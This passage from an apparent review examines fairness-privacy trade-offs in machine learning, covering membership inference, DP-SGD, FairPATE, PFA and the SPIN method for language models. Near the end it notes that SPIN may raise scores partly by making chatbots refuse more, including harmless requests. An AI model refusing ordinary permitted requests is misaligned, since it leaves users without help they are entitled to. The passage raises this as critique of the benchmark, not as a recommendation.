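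Every score in the table falls when noise is added, so the gaps narrow by levelling down. Nichani and colleagues describe part of the second example as free fairness, because some noisy classifiers had a smaller gap than clean-data classifiers with the same accuracy. But a developer with clean data could always add the noise too, so the noisy classifiers can only have looked better because the clean-data curve, which came from adjusting a simple classifier in one way, fell short of the Pareto front.

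On real data, the difference between men and women in six numerical features of Adult barely changed as the noise grew. On MNIST, with pairs of digits standing in for two groups, the difference shrank. These results don't conflict with the DP-SGD experiments, because Nichani and colleagues used a different method. They added noise to the inputs, clipped no gradients and assumed a separate classifier for each group, so a large group could not outweigh a small one in a shared model. They also measured privacy by the amount of noise, without converting it to ε.

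### What equalizing error rates does to membership risk

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied whether fairness costs privacy. They trained models with and without an equalized-odds constraint and ran a membership inference attack on each. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, which is set separately for each of the four combinations of group and true label. Random guessing would be right half the time. They chose the thresholds that worked best, so the results are close to the worst case for this kind of attack.

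The synthetic data had 2,500 records, and only about 25 of the training records belonged to the smallest category, people in the minority group with a negative label. The table shows results for that category and the test accuracy for people in the majority group with a negative label, all as percentages.

| Model | Training accuracy, smallest category | Test accuracy, smallest category | Attack accuracy, smallest category | Test accuracy, majority group |
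|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.2 | 39.1 | 63.9 | 84.7 |
| Constraint during training | 80.1 | 49.2 | 68.8 | 79.2 |
| Adjustment after training | 48.4 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The constraint raised accuracy by 28 points on the 25 training records but by only 10 points on new people in the same category. So the model had partly memorized those records, which made them easier to identify. For one record, the attack's success rose from 63 to 93 per cent. Adjusting the finished model made the attack less accurate, but only by lowering accuracy for the majority group by 37 points, with almost no gain for the smallest category.

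Privacy risk also depended on the type of fairness constraint. Equal opportunity, which covers only people with a positive label, barely changed the risk for the smallest category. The risk rose when the constraint required the model to fit that category better.

On real data, Chang and Shokri used decision trees and equalized odds on three datasets, two of which they tested with both race and gender. In all five tests, the attack became more accurate on the worst-predicted category. The increase was largest on law school data with race as the sensitive attribute, where the attack's accuracy rose from 71.1 to 81.8 per cent. People in that category lost a good deal of privacy for almost no benefit, because the model's accuracy for them rose from 43.4 to 54.3 per cent on the training data but only from 10.8 to 11.8 per cent on new people.

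Chang and Shokri call the worst-predicted category "unprivileged", but it isn't necessarily a demographic minority. In the law school test, it was people in the larger racial group who had the rare negative label. People with that label in the smaller group also became slightly easier to identify, and the model's accuracy for them fell from 28.6 to 23.3 per cent.

Part of the extra risk may come from the training method rather than the fairness constraint. The method combines several classifiers, which can fit the data more closely than one tree can. On COMPAS, it raised training accuracy from 72.4 to 79.4 per cent even when the fairness limit was too loose to narrow the racial gap. Comparing it with an equally flexible model trained without a constraint would separate the effect of flexibility from that of fairness. The extra risk also depends on model size. In the law school test, the constraint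 raised the attack's accuracy on the worst-predicted category by 2 points when the trees had at most five levels and by 11 points when they had up to ten.

### Auditing more methods, with and without differential privacy

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, using six real tabular datasets and one synthetic one. They compared five fairness methods on decision trees, random forests and neural networks. Three of the methods change the training data, one constrains training, and one adjusts the finished model's scores. They measured accuracy and fairness, and attacked each of the same four kinds of category separately.

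Equalizing groups did not always increase the risk. The training constraint, from the same family as Chang and Shokri's, gave the largest reductions in risk for random forests but performed poorly on decision trees and neural networks. Reweighting the training data reduced the risk slightly in simpler models. Adjusting the scores brought the attacks close to random guessing, as it nearly had in Chang and Shokri's test. However, it reduced accuracy unpredictably, sometimes for the majority and sometimes for the minority. The fairness methods changed overall accuracy by at most about 3 per cent, but they changed accuracy for a single category by as much as 33 per cent.

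The smallest categories were consistently the easiest to attack, with or without a fairness method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model's predictions for its own group is inversely proportional to the group's size. Removing one record takes away 4 per cent of what the model can learn about a group of 25, but only 0.1 per cent for a group of 1,000. The approximation assumes that the model learns about each group largely separately.

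They then added differential privacy, which brought the attacks to within two points of guessing for nearly every category in the real data, whichever fairness method they used. The loss of accuracy was very uneven. The table shows the change, in points, when private random forests with no fairness method replaced ordinary ones.

| Data and groups | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable label | Advantaged group, unfavourable label | Disadvantaged group, favourable label | Advantaged group, favourable label |
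|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, by age | +14.0 | +3.4 | −55.5 | −42.6 |
| COMPAS, by race | +11.6 | +9.5 | −34.8 | −28.1 |
| Healthcare use, by race | +3.3 | +6.5 | −31.7 | −38.5 |

The paper describes the people who lost most as privileged, but the table shows that they were the people in both groups who had a favourable label. On the bank and healthcare data, the private forests classified fewer than 5 per cent of them correctly, so the forests must have predicted the unfavourable label for almost everyone, which leaves almost no gap in true-positive rates between the groups. Suleymanov and colleagues therefore warn that fairness scores often improved under differential privacy only because predictions got worse for every group.

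The fairness methods did little to prevent this collapse. On the bank data, reweighting changed the two large losses to 51.9 and 42.9 points. On COMPAS, the training constraint increased both losses to 53.3 and 45.5 points. Loosening the privacy budget to ε = 5 helped only slightly, as the COMPAS losses without a fairness method were still 30.8 and 27.8 points.

The audit also tested neural networks trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8, and on the bank data the losses were similar. On the law school data, accuracy did not change in any category. With or without DP-SGD, the networks predicted the favourable label for nearly everyone, including almost everyone whose true label was unfavourable, so this test can't show what privacy does.

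### What this implies for a model with several tasks

All six papers studied single-task models, so applying their results to a multi-task model is an extrapolation. DP-SGD normally clips one gradient per example, and in a multi-task model that gradient combines every task's loss. Suppose one photograph's gradients in the shared encoder have length 0.6 for smiling and 0.8 for age, at right angles to each other. Their combined length is 1, so clipping to a maximum length of 1 leaves them unchanged. If the model fits the person's "Attractive" label badly and that task adds a gradient of length 4.9 at right angles to both, the combined length is about 5. Clipping then divides all three gradients by about 5, and the smiling gradient shrinks from 0.6 to 0.12.

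A group that the model fits badly on one task could therefore lose influence on all the others. If the model fits older women worst on the "Attractive" task, the encoder would also learn less about smiles from their photographs. Rare tasks have a different problem, similar to that of the rare digit in the MNIST experiment. If only one photograph in 100 has a label for a task, a batch of 256 contains about two or three useful gradients for it, but the noise is as large as for common tasks.

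Clipping each task separately would stop one task from shrinking the others. But one person could then change the total by up to one full cap per task, so a model with 40 tasks would need 40 times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

Sharing also has an advantage under differential privacy. Three separate models trained on the same photographs have to divide the privacy budget, so a total of ε = 3 allows about ε = 1 for each, while one shared model can use all of it. A rare task might also benefit from features that the encoder learned for common tasks. To test whether a disadvantaged group does better with shared or separate models, researchers could train both at the same total ε and report each group's error on every task.

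Fairness constraints can also reduce privacy. Adding tasks multiplies the small categories that a constraint has to fit. For example, an equalized-odds constraint that included CelebA's "Mustache" label would push the model to correctly classify the three women who have it. The easiest way to do that is to memorize their photographs, and an attacker could then probably tell that they were in the training data.

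## Can one model be tuned for all three goals together?

Fairness training can reveal private information about people in small groups, and private training can widen the gaps between groups, so several methods adjust accuracy, fairness and privacy together. Some produce useful models, but no algorithm can guarantee fairness on every dataset under the strictest form of differential privacy unless it gives everyone the same answer.

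### What no algorithm can guarantee

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal error rates between groups, even if the algorithm knows the whole population. Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a mistake in their proof and proved a stronger result. If a learning algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and must produce a fair classifier whatever the data, then every classifier it produces gives everyone the same answer. This holds for any finite ε, for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and for any allowed gap between groups smaller than 100 percentage points.

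Suppose the algorithm can produce a classifier h from one dataset. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of producing h can change when one record changes, and if δ is zero, a positive probability can't fall to zero. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the algorithm can produce h from all of them.

Suppose h doesn't give everyone the same answer. Then it must refuse someone in one group and approve someone in the other. On a dataset made up only of copies of those two people, h refuses all of one group and approves all of the other. An algorithm that might produce h therefore can't guarantee fairness.

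The theorem rules out very little in practice, because an algorithm fails its fairness condition if an unfair outcome is possible, however unlikely. With 100 records and ε = 1, the probability of producing h on one dataset could be as little as e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of its probability on another. The theorem also requires fairness on every conceivable population, including one made up only of copies of two people, and it requires δ = 0, while DP-SGD uses a small positive δ. Agarwal leaves open what happens with realistic populations, or with algorithms that are fair only with high probability.

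For the second case, Cummings and colleagues had already shown that a private algorithm can be approximately fair with high probability, and described an efficient one that stays accurate. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, developed two private algorithms for equalized odds, both with δ above zero. One adjusts a finished model's predictions and needs each person's group to make a decision. The other builds fairness into training and doesn't need the group afterwards. The trade-offs are milder when the model is allowed to use group membership, but that may legally count as discrimination.

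Exact fairness can also make a classifier useless even without a privacy requirement. Suppose that 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would repay a loan, the groups are equal in size, and nothing else in the data helps to predict repayment. The most accurate rule approves all of A and none of B, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate in both groups for borrowers who would repay. Since the lender can't identify those borrowers within a group, it has to approve the same share of each group. The most accurate way to do that is to approve every applicant, which is right 60 per cent of the time.

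In *On the Impossibility of Non-Trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2022) studied cases where a fairness constraint prevents a classifier from being more accurate than a trivial one. *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity* (2024) proves that for some data, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly gives everyone the same prediction. It also works out when a useful classifier exists. The problem arises only if the features don't fully determine the label, because a perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity.

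### Rare kinds of people

A more practical limit comes from small groups. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) allow δ above zero and ask how unfair an accurate private model must be when the data contain many rare subpopulations. In CelebA, for example, sorting the 160,000 training photographs by all 40 labels gives some large subpopulations and many with only one photograph.

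A private model can't learn much from one record. Suppose a label has ten equally likely values, so a model is right 10 per cent of the time about a kind of person missing from its training data. With ε = 1.11 and δ = 0.01, adding one such person to the data can raise that to at most 31 per cent. The model can still be accurate overall, because most people belong to common subpopulations. In Sanyal and colleagues' first theorem, overall error is at most 2.5 per cent, while error on rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher.

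That theorem assumes that the algorithm never makes a mistake about a subpopulation that appears more than once in the data, which is too strong an assumption for a private algorithm. If a model were never wrong about a subpopulation that appears twice, differential privacy would limit its error rate to 1 per cent on one that appears once and about 4 per cent on one it has never seen. No algorithm can predict the labels of unseen subpopulations that well when those labels are unrelated to the rest of the data. Sanyal and colleagues' second theorem allows some mistakes on common subpopulations, so real private algorithms can meet its assumptions.

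They also prove that a model with very strict privacy can be fair if it gives up accuracy, but this closes the gap between groups by making the model worse for those it served better.

### How much data would be enough

More data eases all of these conflicts, and Watson proposes a formula for how much a developer needs. If d is the number of features, p the minority's share of the data and F the largest acceptable gap, the number of records should be on the order of

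d/(ε² · p · F²).

Halving the privacy budget therefore quadruples the data needed, and halving the minority's share doubles it. The formula is a rough guide. It comes from two requirements, one for accuracy and one for fairness, and meeting the larger one satisfies both. Watson's formula overestimates the data needed because it multiplies the fairness requirement by the number of features, which comes from the accuracy requirement.

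Watson also reproduces an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler that shows how loose the formula is. They trained four neural networks to predict income on the Adult census data: one with DP-SGD, one with a penalty on the demographic-parity gap, one with both, and one with neither.

| Network | ε | Accuracy, % | Demographic-parity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.1 | 13.1 |
| Fairness penalty | none | 79.3 | 5.7 |
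| Private | 0.1 | 84.0 | 13.6 |
| Private with fairness penalty | 0.1 | 83.0 | 4.8 |

The network with both protections lost about one point of accuracy and had the smallest gap. Watson's text describes it as losing the most accuracy, but in the table the network with only the fairness penalty lost more. That network's accuracy varied by 3.5 points between runs, so its larger loss may be due to chance.

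Watson's formula gives roughly 1.7 million records for 14 features, a minority of about a third, ε = 0.1 and a gap of at most 5 points. The Adult dataset has about 48,000. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but a developer couldn't use it to plan how much data to collect.

Logistic regression, a simpler model, did much worse on the same data. With both protections, its gap was only 0.3 points, but its accuracy was 74.9 per cent, slightly below the 76 per cent from predicting a low income for everyone. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the privacy budget, which was the same for both.

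### Withholding answers to stay fair and private

A developer might first make the training data fair and then train privately on the result. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, proved that this can weaken the privacy guarantee. They analysed a procedure that goes through the records in order and drops any that would push the demographic-parity gap above a limit γ. Removing one person from the data can change which other people the procedure keeps. If the training step has a budget of ε, the proven budget for both steps together is K · ε, where, for two groups,

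K = 2 + ⌈2γ/(1 − γ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. K is 2 when the procedure allows no gap and 3 when it allows any gap up to a third. A budget of 1 thus becomes 2 or 3.

Yaghini and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the gap on a separate public dataset. Their first method, FairDP-SGD, adds a penalty for this gap to the loss that DP-SGD minimizes. The public records need sensitive attributes but not correct answers.

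Their second method, FairPATE, builds on an earlier technique in which several models vote on labels:

1. Split the private records into separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled public example, count their votes for each label and add noise to the counts.
3. If no label has a clear majority, leave the example unlabelled. Disagreement means that a few private records could decide the vote, so answering would use up more of the privacy budget.
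4. Otherwise take the label with the most votes, but withhold it if issuing it would push the gap among the labels issued so far above γ.
5. Train a "student" model on the labelled public examples and release only the student.

For example, suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and the teachers have given the positive label to 17 of 49 women and 30 of 100 men, a gap of 4.7 points. If they vote to give another woman the positive label, the women's rate would rise to 18 of 50, or 36 per cent, and the gap to 6 points, so FairPATE withholds the label. This check uses only public examples and labels that the noise already protects, so it causes no further privacy loss.

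After training, both methods also withhold any answer that would push the gap over the limit. This adds a fourth quantity, coverage, which is the share of people who get an answer. The table shows results for predicting gender from UTKFace photographs, with race as the sensitive attribute. Yaghini and colleagues picked each model to put one of the three goals first.

| Priority | Method | ε | Gap, points | Accuracy, % | Coverage, % |
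|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | FairPATE | 8.65 | 1 | 83.8 | 78 |
| Fairness | FairDP-SGD | 8 | 1 | 81.2 | 72 |
| Privacy | FairPATE | 2 | 13 | 74.0 | 98 |
| Privacy | FairDP-SGD | 2 | 15 | 75.3 | 99 |
| Accuracy | FairPATE | 10 | 20 | 82.9 | 97 |
| Accuracy | FairDP-SGD | 10 | 10 | 81.3 | 96 |

FairPATE appears more accurate when fairness has priority than when accuracy does, probably because accuracy is measured only on people who got an answer, and the model withheld answers from 22 per cent of people when fairness came first. If every withheld answer counted as a mistake, FairPATE's accuracy would be about 65 per cent with fairness first and 80 per cent with accuracy first. A plot of only accuracy, fairness gap and ε would not show this loss.

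Withholding answers can also move unfairness elsewhere. A lender using this filter would withhold approvals from the group with more approvals and refusals from the group with fewer. Whether the whole system is fair then depends on what happens to those applicants, for instance whether a loan officer decides their cases.

Yaghini and colleagues found FairPATE more accurate at larger privacy budgets with tight fairness limits. But on a coloured version of the MNIST digits, at ε = 1 and a fairness gap of 10 points, FairDP-SGD was 88.8 per cent accurate and FairPATE 73.8 per cent. Both methods need a public dataset that resembles the private one, which a hospital or a court may not have.

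### Searching over settings

A developer can also combine existing tools and search for good settings. *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning* (Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes, 2023) describes a system called PFairDP that does this. One module reduces unfairness, either by altering the training data or by changing uncertain decisions, as reject option classification does. Another applies DP-SGD, and a third sets ordinary training options, such as batch size and learning rate.

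Each combination of settings gives an accuracy, a fairness gap and an ε. PFairDP searches these combinations with Bayesian optimization instead of trying a full grid. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the results for untried settings, and trains next with the settings that should increase the hypervolume most. It repeats this for a fixed number of runs. The user gets a three-dimensional trade-off curve and doesn't have to choose a fairness limit or privacy budget in advance.

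The reported privacy budgets may be too low because they appear to cover only the DP-SGD step, although the module that alters the training data also uses private records. Yaghini and colleagues' theorem covers a different way of altering data, so it doesn't give the size of the error here, but the same problem could arise. Tuning on private records also adds some privacy loss.

### Hiding the sensitive attribute

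PFA, a method by Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), takes a different approach to privacy. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, they don't use differential privacy at all, and instead train a model to hide a person's sex. PFA has three neural networks:

- The generator is an encoder that turns a person's record into a new representation.
- The predictor uses the representation to answer the main question, such as whether the person has a high income.
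- The discriminator uses the same representation to guess the person's sex.

The discriminator trains to guess well, while the generator trains to make it fail. Developers call this adversarial training, and they discard the discriminator once training ends. The generator minimizes

α × prediction loss + β × hiding loss + γ × fairness loss,

where the three weights add up to 1 (here γ is a weight, not FairPATE's limit). The prediction loss is large when the predictor is wrong. The fairness loss is the difference between the average predicted scores of men and women. If the discriminator gives a probability q that someone is female, the hiding loss for that person is −log q − log(1 − q). This is smallest, at about 1.39, when q is one half and the discriminator can't tell. At q = 0.9 it is 2.41. The predictor trains on the prediction and fairness losses with equal weight.

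Ekanayake and colleagues also adjust α, β and γ automatically, using a rule based on Adam, a standard training algorithm. The rule is meant to raise the weight of whichever loss makes up most of the total. If the fairness loss made up 60 per cent of the total, its weight would rise fastest.

As published, the rule probably doesn't favour the largest loss. Adam divides each step by the typical size of earlier ones, so the first update raises all three weights by the same amount, whatever the losses are. Later updates depend more on whether a loss's share of the total is growing than on the loss's size. The hiding loss never falls below 1.39, even when the discriminator is guessing, while the fairness loss can't exceed 1. A rule that did favour the largest loss would therefore often keep raising the weight on hiding after the generator had hidden everything.

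The reported savings in computing time are also overstated. Ekanayake and colleagues compare their rule's 50 updates with a grid of 9,261 weight combinations, and report that the rule was 16 times faster on the smallest dataset and more than 50 times faster on the largest. But the weights have to add up to 1. If the grid runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, only 231 combinations do, which is less than five times as many runs as the rule needed.

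### What PFA achieved

Ekanayake and colleagues tested PFA on five datasets with sex as the sensitive attribute: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, MEPS (a survey of healthcare use) and a dataset on the gender pay gap with 344,287 records. They compared PFA with PFairDP, with a private method called FairDP, and with adding either Gaussian or Laplace noise to the data. To measure privacy, they trained a separate classifier to guess each person's sex from the model's output, and treated 50 per cent as the ideal score for this attack.

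| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, % | Demographic-parity gap | Sex guessed correctly, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | PFA | 83.2 | 0.016 | 67.2 |
| Adult | PFairDP | 83.0 | 0.060 | 89.0 |
| Adult | Gaussian noise | 82.7 | 0.078 | 68.1 |
| COMPAS | PFA | 67.1 | 0.036 | 54.8 |
| COMPAS | PFairDP | 79.0 | 0.120 | 88.0 |
| COMPAS | Gaussian noise | 60.9 | 0.069 | 80.4 |
| MEPS | PFA | 97.6 | 0.126 | 57.2 |
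| MEPS | PFairDP | 80.2 | 0.018 | 66.3 |
| MEPS | Gaussian noise | 94.3 | 0.018 | 60.4 |

On Adult, PFA had the best score on all three measures. On COMPAS, it was 12 points less accurate than PFairDP, but its gap was less than a third as large. PFA also had the best scores on the other two datasets, with 91.7 per cent accuracy and a gap of 0.014 on the pay data, and 81.8 per cent and 0.027 on German credit. The German credit result is uncertain, because accuracy varied by 12 points between runs.

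On MEPS, PFA had the widest gap of the five methods, slightly wider than the gap in the true labels (0.119). A model that is right 97.6 per cent of the time reproduces nearly all of the difference between men and women in the data. PFA's true-positive rates for men and women were only about a point apart, so it would look fair by equal opportunity and unfair by demographic parity.

The reverse happened on the pay data, where the demographic-parity gap was about one point but men's and women's true-positive rates differed by 33 points. The paper's equalized-odds score of 0.078 can't be right, because the paper defines it as the average of the true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps, so it must be at least half of 0.33.

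### How far to trust these results

Ekanayake and colleagues tried 50 settings each for PFA and PFairDP, and 80 for each kind of noise. They kept the runs with a gap of at most 5 points in which the attacker guessed at most 65 per cent of people correctly, or the runs nearest those limits if none qualified. Every score is an average over the five most accurate of these runs. If they chose the runs by their test scores, as seems likely, the results would be somewhat worse on new data. The published spread measures how much these five runs differ, not how much PFA varies when it is retrained.

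The privacy comparison has a more serious flaw, because the two sexes aren't equally common. In COMPAS, 80.9 per cent of the records are male, so an attacker could reach that accuracy by always guessing "male". The attack on PFA was only 54.8 per cent accurate, so either the attacker was badly trained or the test used an unreported balanced sample. The attack on the Gaussian-noise model scored 80.4 per cent, about the same as always guessing "male". It may therefore have revealed nothing about sex, yet it appears in the comparison as a serious leak.

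The Adult dataset has a similar imbalance. In Xu and colleagues' version, always guessing "male" would be right 67.5 per cent of the time. The attack on PFA did no better, at 67.2 per cent, which is a good result for PFA. But the attack on Gaussian noise did barely better than guessing "male", at 68.1 per cent. PFA's clear privacy advantage on Adult was over PFairDP.

Balanced accuracy would have avoided the problem. It averages the share of men and the share of women that the attacker identifies correctly, so always guessing "male" scores 50 per cent. It also exposes predictors that have no fairness gap only because they give everyone the same answer. *TrustFed* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) describes data in which 70 per cent of the true answers are positive, so always answering yes gives 70 per cent accuracy but only 50 per cent balanced accuracy.

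TrustFed is for organizations that train a model together without pooling their records. It uses balanced accuracy as a training goal. Each organization adds noise to its model's parameters and scores before sharing them, and a central server uses Bayesian optimization to choose the learning rate and the weight on fairness.

PFA's privacy test also covers only one kind of risk. A stronger attacker might still succeed, as stronger attackers did in tests by Song and Shmatikov and by Öztürk and colleagues. The attack Ekanayake and colleagues tested uses only the model's final predictions, although they call it "white-box", which normally means the attacker can see inside the model. An attacker with access to the generator's representation would have much more information. PFA also gives no protection against membership inference, because nothing limits how much one person's record can change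 the model.

PFairDP uses differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data but not new people. The noise methods have the opposite strength. Ekanayake and colleagues therefore scored PFairDP on a kind of privacy it was not designed to provide, and they did not report its ε.

For PFA, privacy and fairness are nearly the same goal. If men and women receive the same distribution of scores, the demographic-parity gap is zero and an attacker can't learn anyone's sex from a score. PFA's results are therefore weak evidence about whether developers can reconcile fairness with differential privacy, because those two goals conflict.

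A further experiment raises doubts about the data. Ekanayake and colleagues set each of the three weights to zero in turn. In two of the three settings, accuracy was 99.8 or 100 per cent on COMPAS and 99.5 or 100 per cent on German credit. Real models don't predict reoffending nearly that well, and Demelius and colleagues' ordinary model scored 65.3 per cent on COMPAS. One of the input features may contain the answer, or accuracy may have been measured on the training data. Either problem could affect the main results too. It is also unclear which goal each setting removed, because the loss formula uses β for hiding and γ for fairness, but the discussion of the experiment swaps them.

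One of those settings shows why equal decisions don't ensure privacy. On Adult, the model had no demographic-parity gap, but the attacker guessed everyone's sex correctly. Accuracy was 73.8 per cent, so the model probably predicted a low income for nearly everyone. Its scores must still have differed slightly between men and women, and the attacker used the difference.

Ekanayake and colleagues left FairDP-SGD and FairPATE out of their comparison. They write that this was partly because those methods are for decentralized training and address at most two of the three goals. But both methods train on centralized data, and Yaghini and colleagues reported accuracy, fairness and privacy for each. A comparison with these methods would have been more informative than one with added noise. PFA is "multitask" only in the sense that it trains a predictor and an adversary together. It makes one prediction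 and protects one yes-or-no attribute, so a face model with three heads and several sensitive attributes would be a much harder test.

### Fairness and privacy in language models

Researchers who study chatbots use "fairness" and "privacy" differently. *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model's fairness awareness as the share of fairness-related requests that it handles appropriately, for example by declining to write something discriminatory. Privacy awareness is the same share for requests about private information, such as someone's social security number. The requests came from the safety benchmark Salad-Bench, and a second language model judged the answers. These scores don't compare demographic groups or limit what the model reveals about its training data.

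When Qian and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few thousand examples of good answers about privacy, privacy awareness rose but fairness awareness fell. Fairness awareness still fell when they added an equal number of examples about fairness. They suspect that some "neurons", by which they mean single adjustable numbers in the network, affect both kinds of answer, so training that improves one damages the other.

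Their remedy, SPIN, requires no training:

1. Estimate how much each number matters for good answers about fairness, by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss.
2. Do the same for privacy, and for general tasks.
3. Find the numbers that matter most for both fairness and privacy, and leave out any that also matter for general tasks.
4. Set the remaining ones to zero.

SPIN changes at most a few thousand of a model's roughly seven billion parameters. The table gives results, in per cent, for the original models, for versions fine-tuned on examples about both fairness and privacy, and for models modified with SPIN.

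| Model | Fairness, original | Fairness, fine-tuned | Fairness, SPIN | Privacy, original | Privacy, fine-tuned | Privacy, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8 | 54.2 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 55.7 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 71.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 55.0 | 40.5 | 57.8 | 37.6 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 73.9 | 54.8 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 67.6 | 84.3 |

SPIN improved both scores on all four models. For Qwen2-7B, Qian and colleagues report relative gains of 12.2 per cent in fairness and 14.0 per cent in privacy, equal to 8 and 10 percentage points. Fairness rose by only about one point on Mistral, and fine-tuning raised privacy awareness more than SPIN did on Mistral and Vicuna. SPIN hardly changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and setting randomly chosen numbers to zero didn't produce the same gains.

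The results are weaker evidence for a conflict between fairness and privacy, because fine-tuning lowered both the fairness and privacy scores on Llama2, and a different fine-tuning method, ReFT, lowered both on Mistral, Vicuna and Llama2. Perhaps fine-tuning on a small dataset damages a model's earlier safety training, and the privacy examples sometimes make up for the damage. Fine-tuning the models on the same number of unrelated examples would show how much of the fall in fairness awareness is due to the privacy examples.

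SPIN may also work partly by making models more cautious. After SPIN, Qwen2-7B used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, and a refusal usually counts as a good answer to requests like these. A model that refused every request would probably score close to 100 per cent on both measures. Testing SPIN on harmless requests that mention race or personal details, such as a question about the history of segregation or help with the user's own tax form, would show whether the model had learned to distinguish them from harmful ones.

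## Why do authors of these models warn about bias and privacy?

Papers on models that predict people's traits, emotions or health often warn that the models could treat groups unfairly or expose private information. Four such papers from 2025 and 2026 measure most of the unfairness they warn about but less of the privacy risk.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 faces with eight image generators and used other models to label each face's gender, race, age and attractiveness. They warn that these labels are crude and sometimes wrong, and they measured the error rate. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, warn that an accurate model of facial expressions can still be unfair, and they tested seven models for this. Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *FairDeFace*, warn that software for disguising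 faces may protect some groups less than others. They ran more than 500 experiments on privacy and fairness. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, warn that privacy controls often keep developers from seeing the demographic data they need to reduce bias. They scored their remedies on accuracy and fairness, and for privacy they relied on rules about who may share what.

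### Labels that people would dispute

Like CelebA's "Attractive" label, the labels in other attractiveness datasets record opinions. Wei and colleagues point out that in SCUT-FBP5500, a widely used one, 60 raters each scored more than 5,000 faces. So few raters can't represent many tastes, and they probably got tired. Wei and colleagues therefore retrained their attractiveness models on AHEAD, a dataset with more variety in age, gender and race. That gives a better estimate of average opinion, which may still favour the young.

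Wei and colleagues took gender, race and age labels from FairFace, a multi-task model that recognizes only two genders. They defend this by arguing that a generated face belongs to nobody, so the label describes how a generator draws men and women, not anyone's identity. That defence is reasonable for their study, but it doesn't apply to CelebA or any model run on real photographs, where the label can be wrong about the person.

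Race was harder to classify. Wei and colleagues started with five categories, but FairFace did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the others, so they merged these with Middle Eastern faces into "Others", leaving four categories. They also asked 19 people to classify faces by race. The raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97 per cent of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. A better classifier might therefore not help much, because a face alone may not show which of these categories a person would choose.

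Merging groups also discards information. When Wei and colleagues asked for angry faces instead of neutral ones, the share of "Others" rose by 4.7 points, and when they asked for surprised faces it fell by 9.9. They decline to interpret the changes because they can't tell which of the merged groups grew or shrank. They acknowledge that the merger limits how well the study represents people who already face discrimination. A fairness audit with the same four categories would have a similar problem, since a model could favour Latino applicants and reject Indian ones while the average for "Others" looked normal.

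Emotion labels can be disputed too. Hosseini and colleagues list cultural differences in how annotators read expressions as one source of bias. They found significant demographic bias, mostly by race, in four common expression datasets (AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB). AffectNet had the most and Fer2013 the least. Some of their statistics measure how strongly emotion labels are associated with a person's demographic group. Suppose annotators labelled 60 per cent of women "happy" but only 40 per cent of men. The difference could come from the choice of photographs, the annotators' expectations or how often the people smiled, and such a statistic can't separate the three.

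### Errors that pass from one model to another

Researchers use FairFace to audit other systems, so its mistakes can end up in their findings. Wei and colleagues tested it on photographs of real people and found it 97 per cent accurate for gender, 90 per cent for race and 73 per cent for age. The age figure combines three datasets. FairFace scored 86 per cent on one and did worse on the two that include children and teenagers. Most of its age errors put a person in a neighbouring age band. FairFace was also much less accurate for race on people who aren't White, which the overall figures don't show.

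Mistakes of this kind usually make a biased system look fairer. The lender in the first section approves 56 per cent of group A and 31 per cent of group B, a gap of 25 points. Suppose the groups are the same size, and an auditor who doesn't know anyone's group uses a tool that mislabels 10 per cent of each, regardless of the lender's decision. A tenth of the people labelled A are from B, and a tenth of those labelled B are from A, so the auditor measures rates of 53.5 and 33.5 per cent, a gap of 20 points. An error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, so a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time halves it. If the tool's mistakes are related to the decision, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

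Large findings can hold despite these errors. Wei and colleagues estimate that young Black women and girls would make up 5.27 per cent of faces if the generators matched the world's population and age, race and gender were independent. The eight generators averaged 1.3 per cent. FairFace would have had to miss about three-quarters of these faces to cause the shortfall by itself, which is far more than its tested error rates suggest. Most of the generators were also below the average. Wan2.1 reached 6.4 per cent, but four generators produced no such faces, and the average without Wan2.1 is 0.6 per cent.

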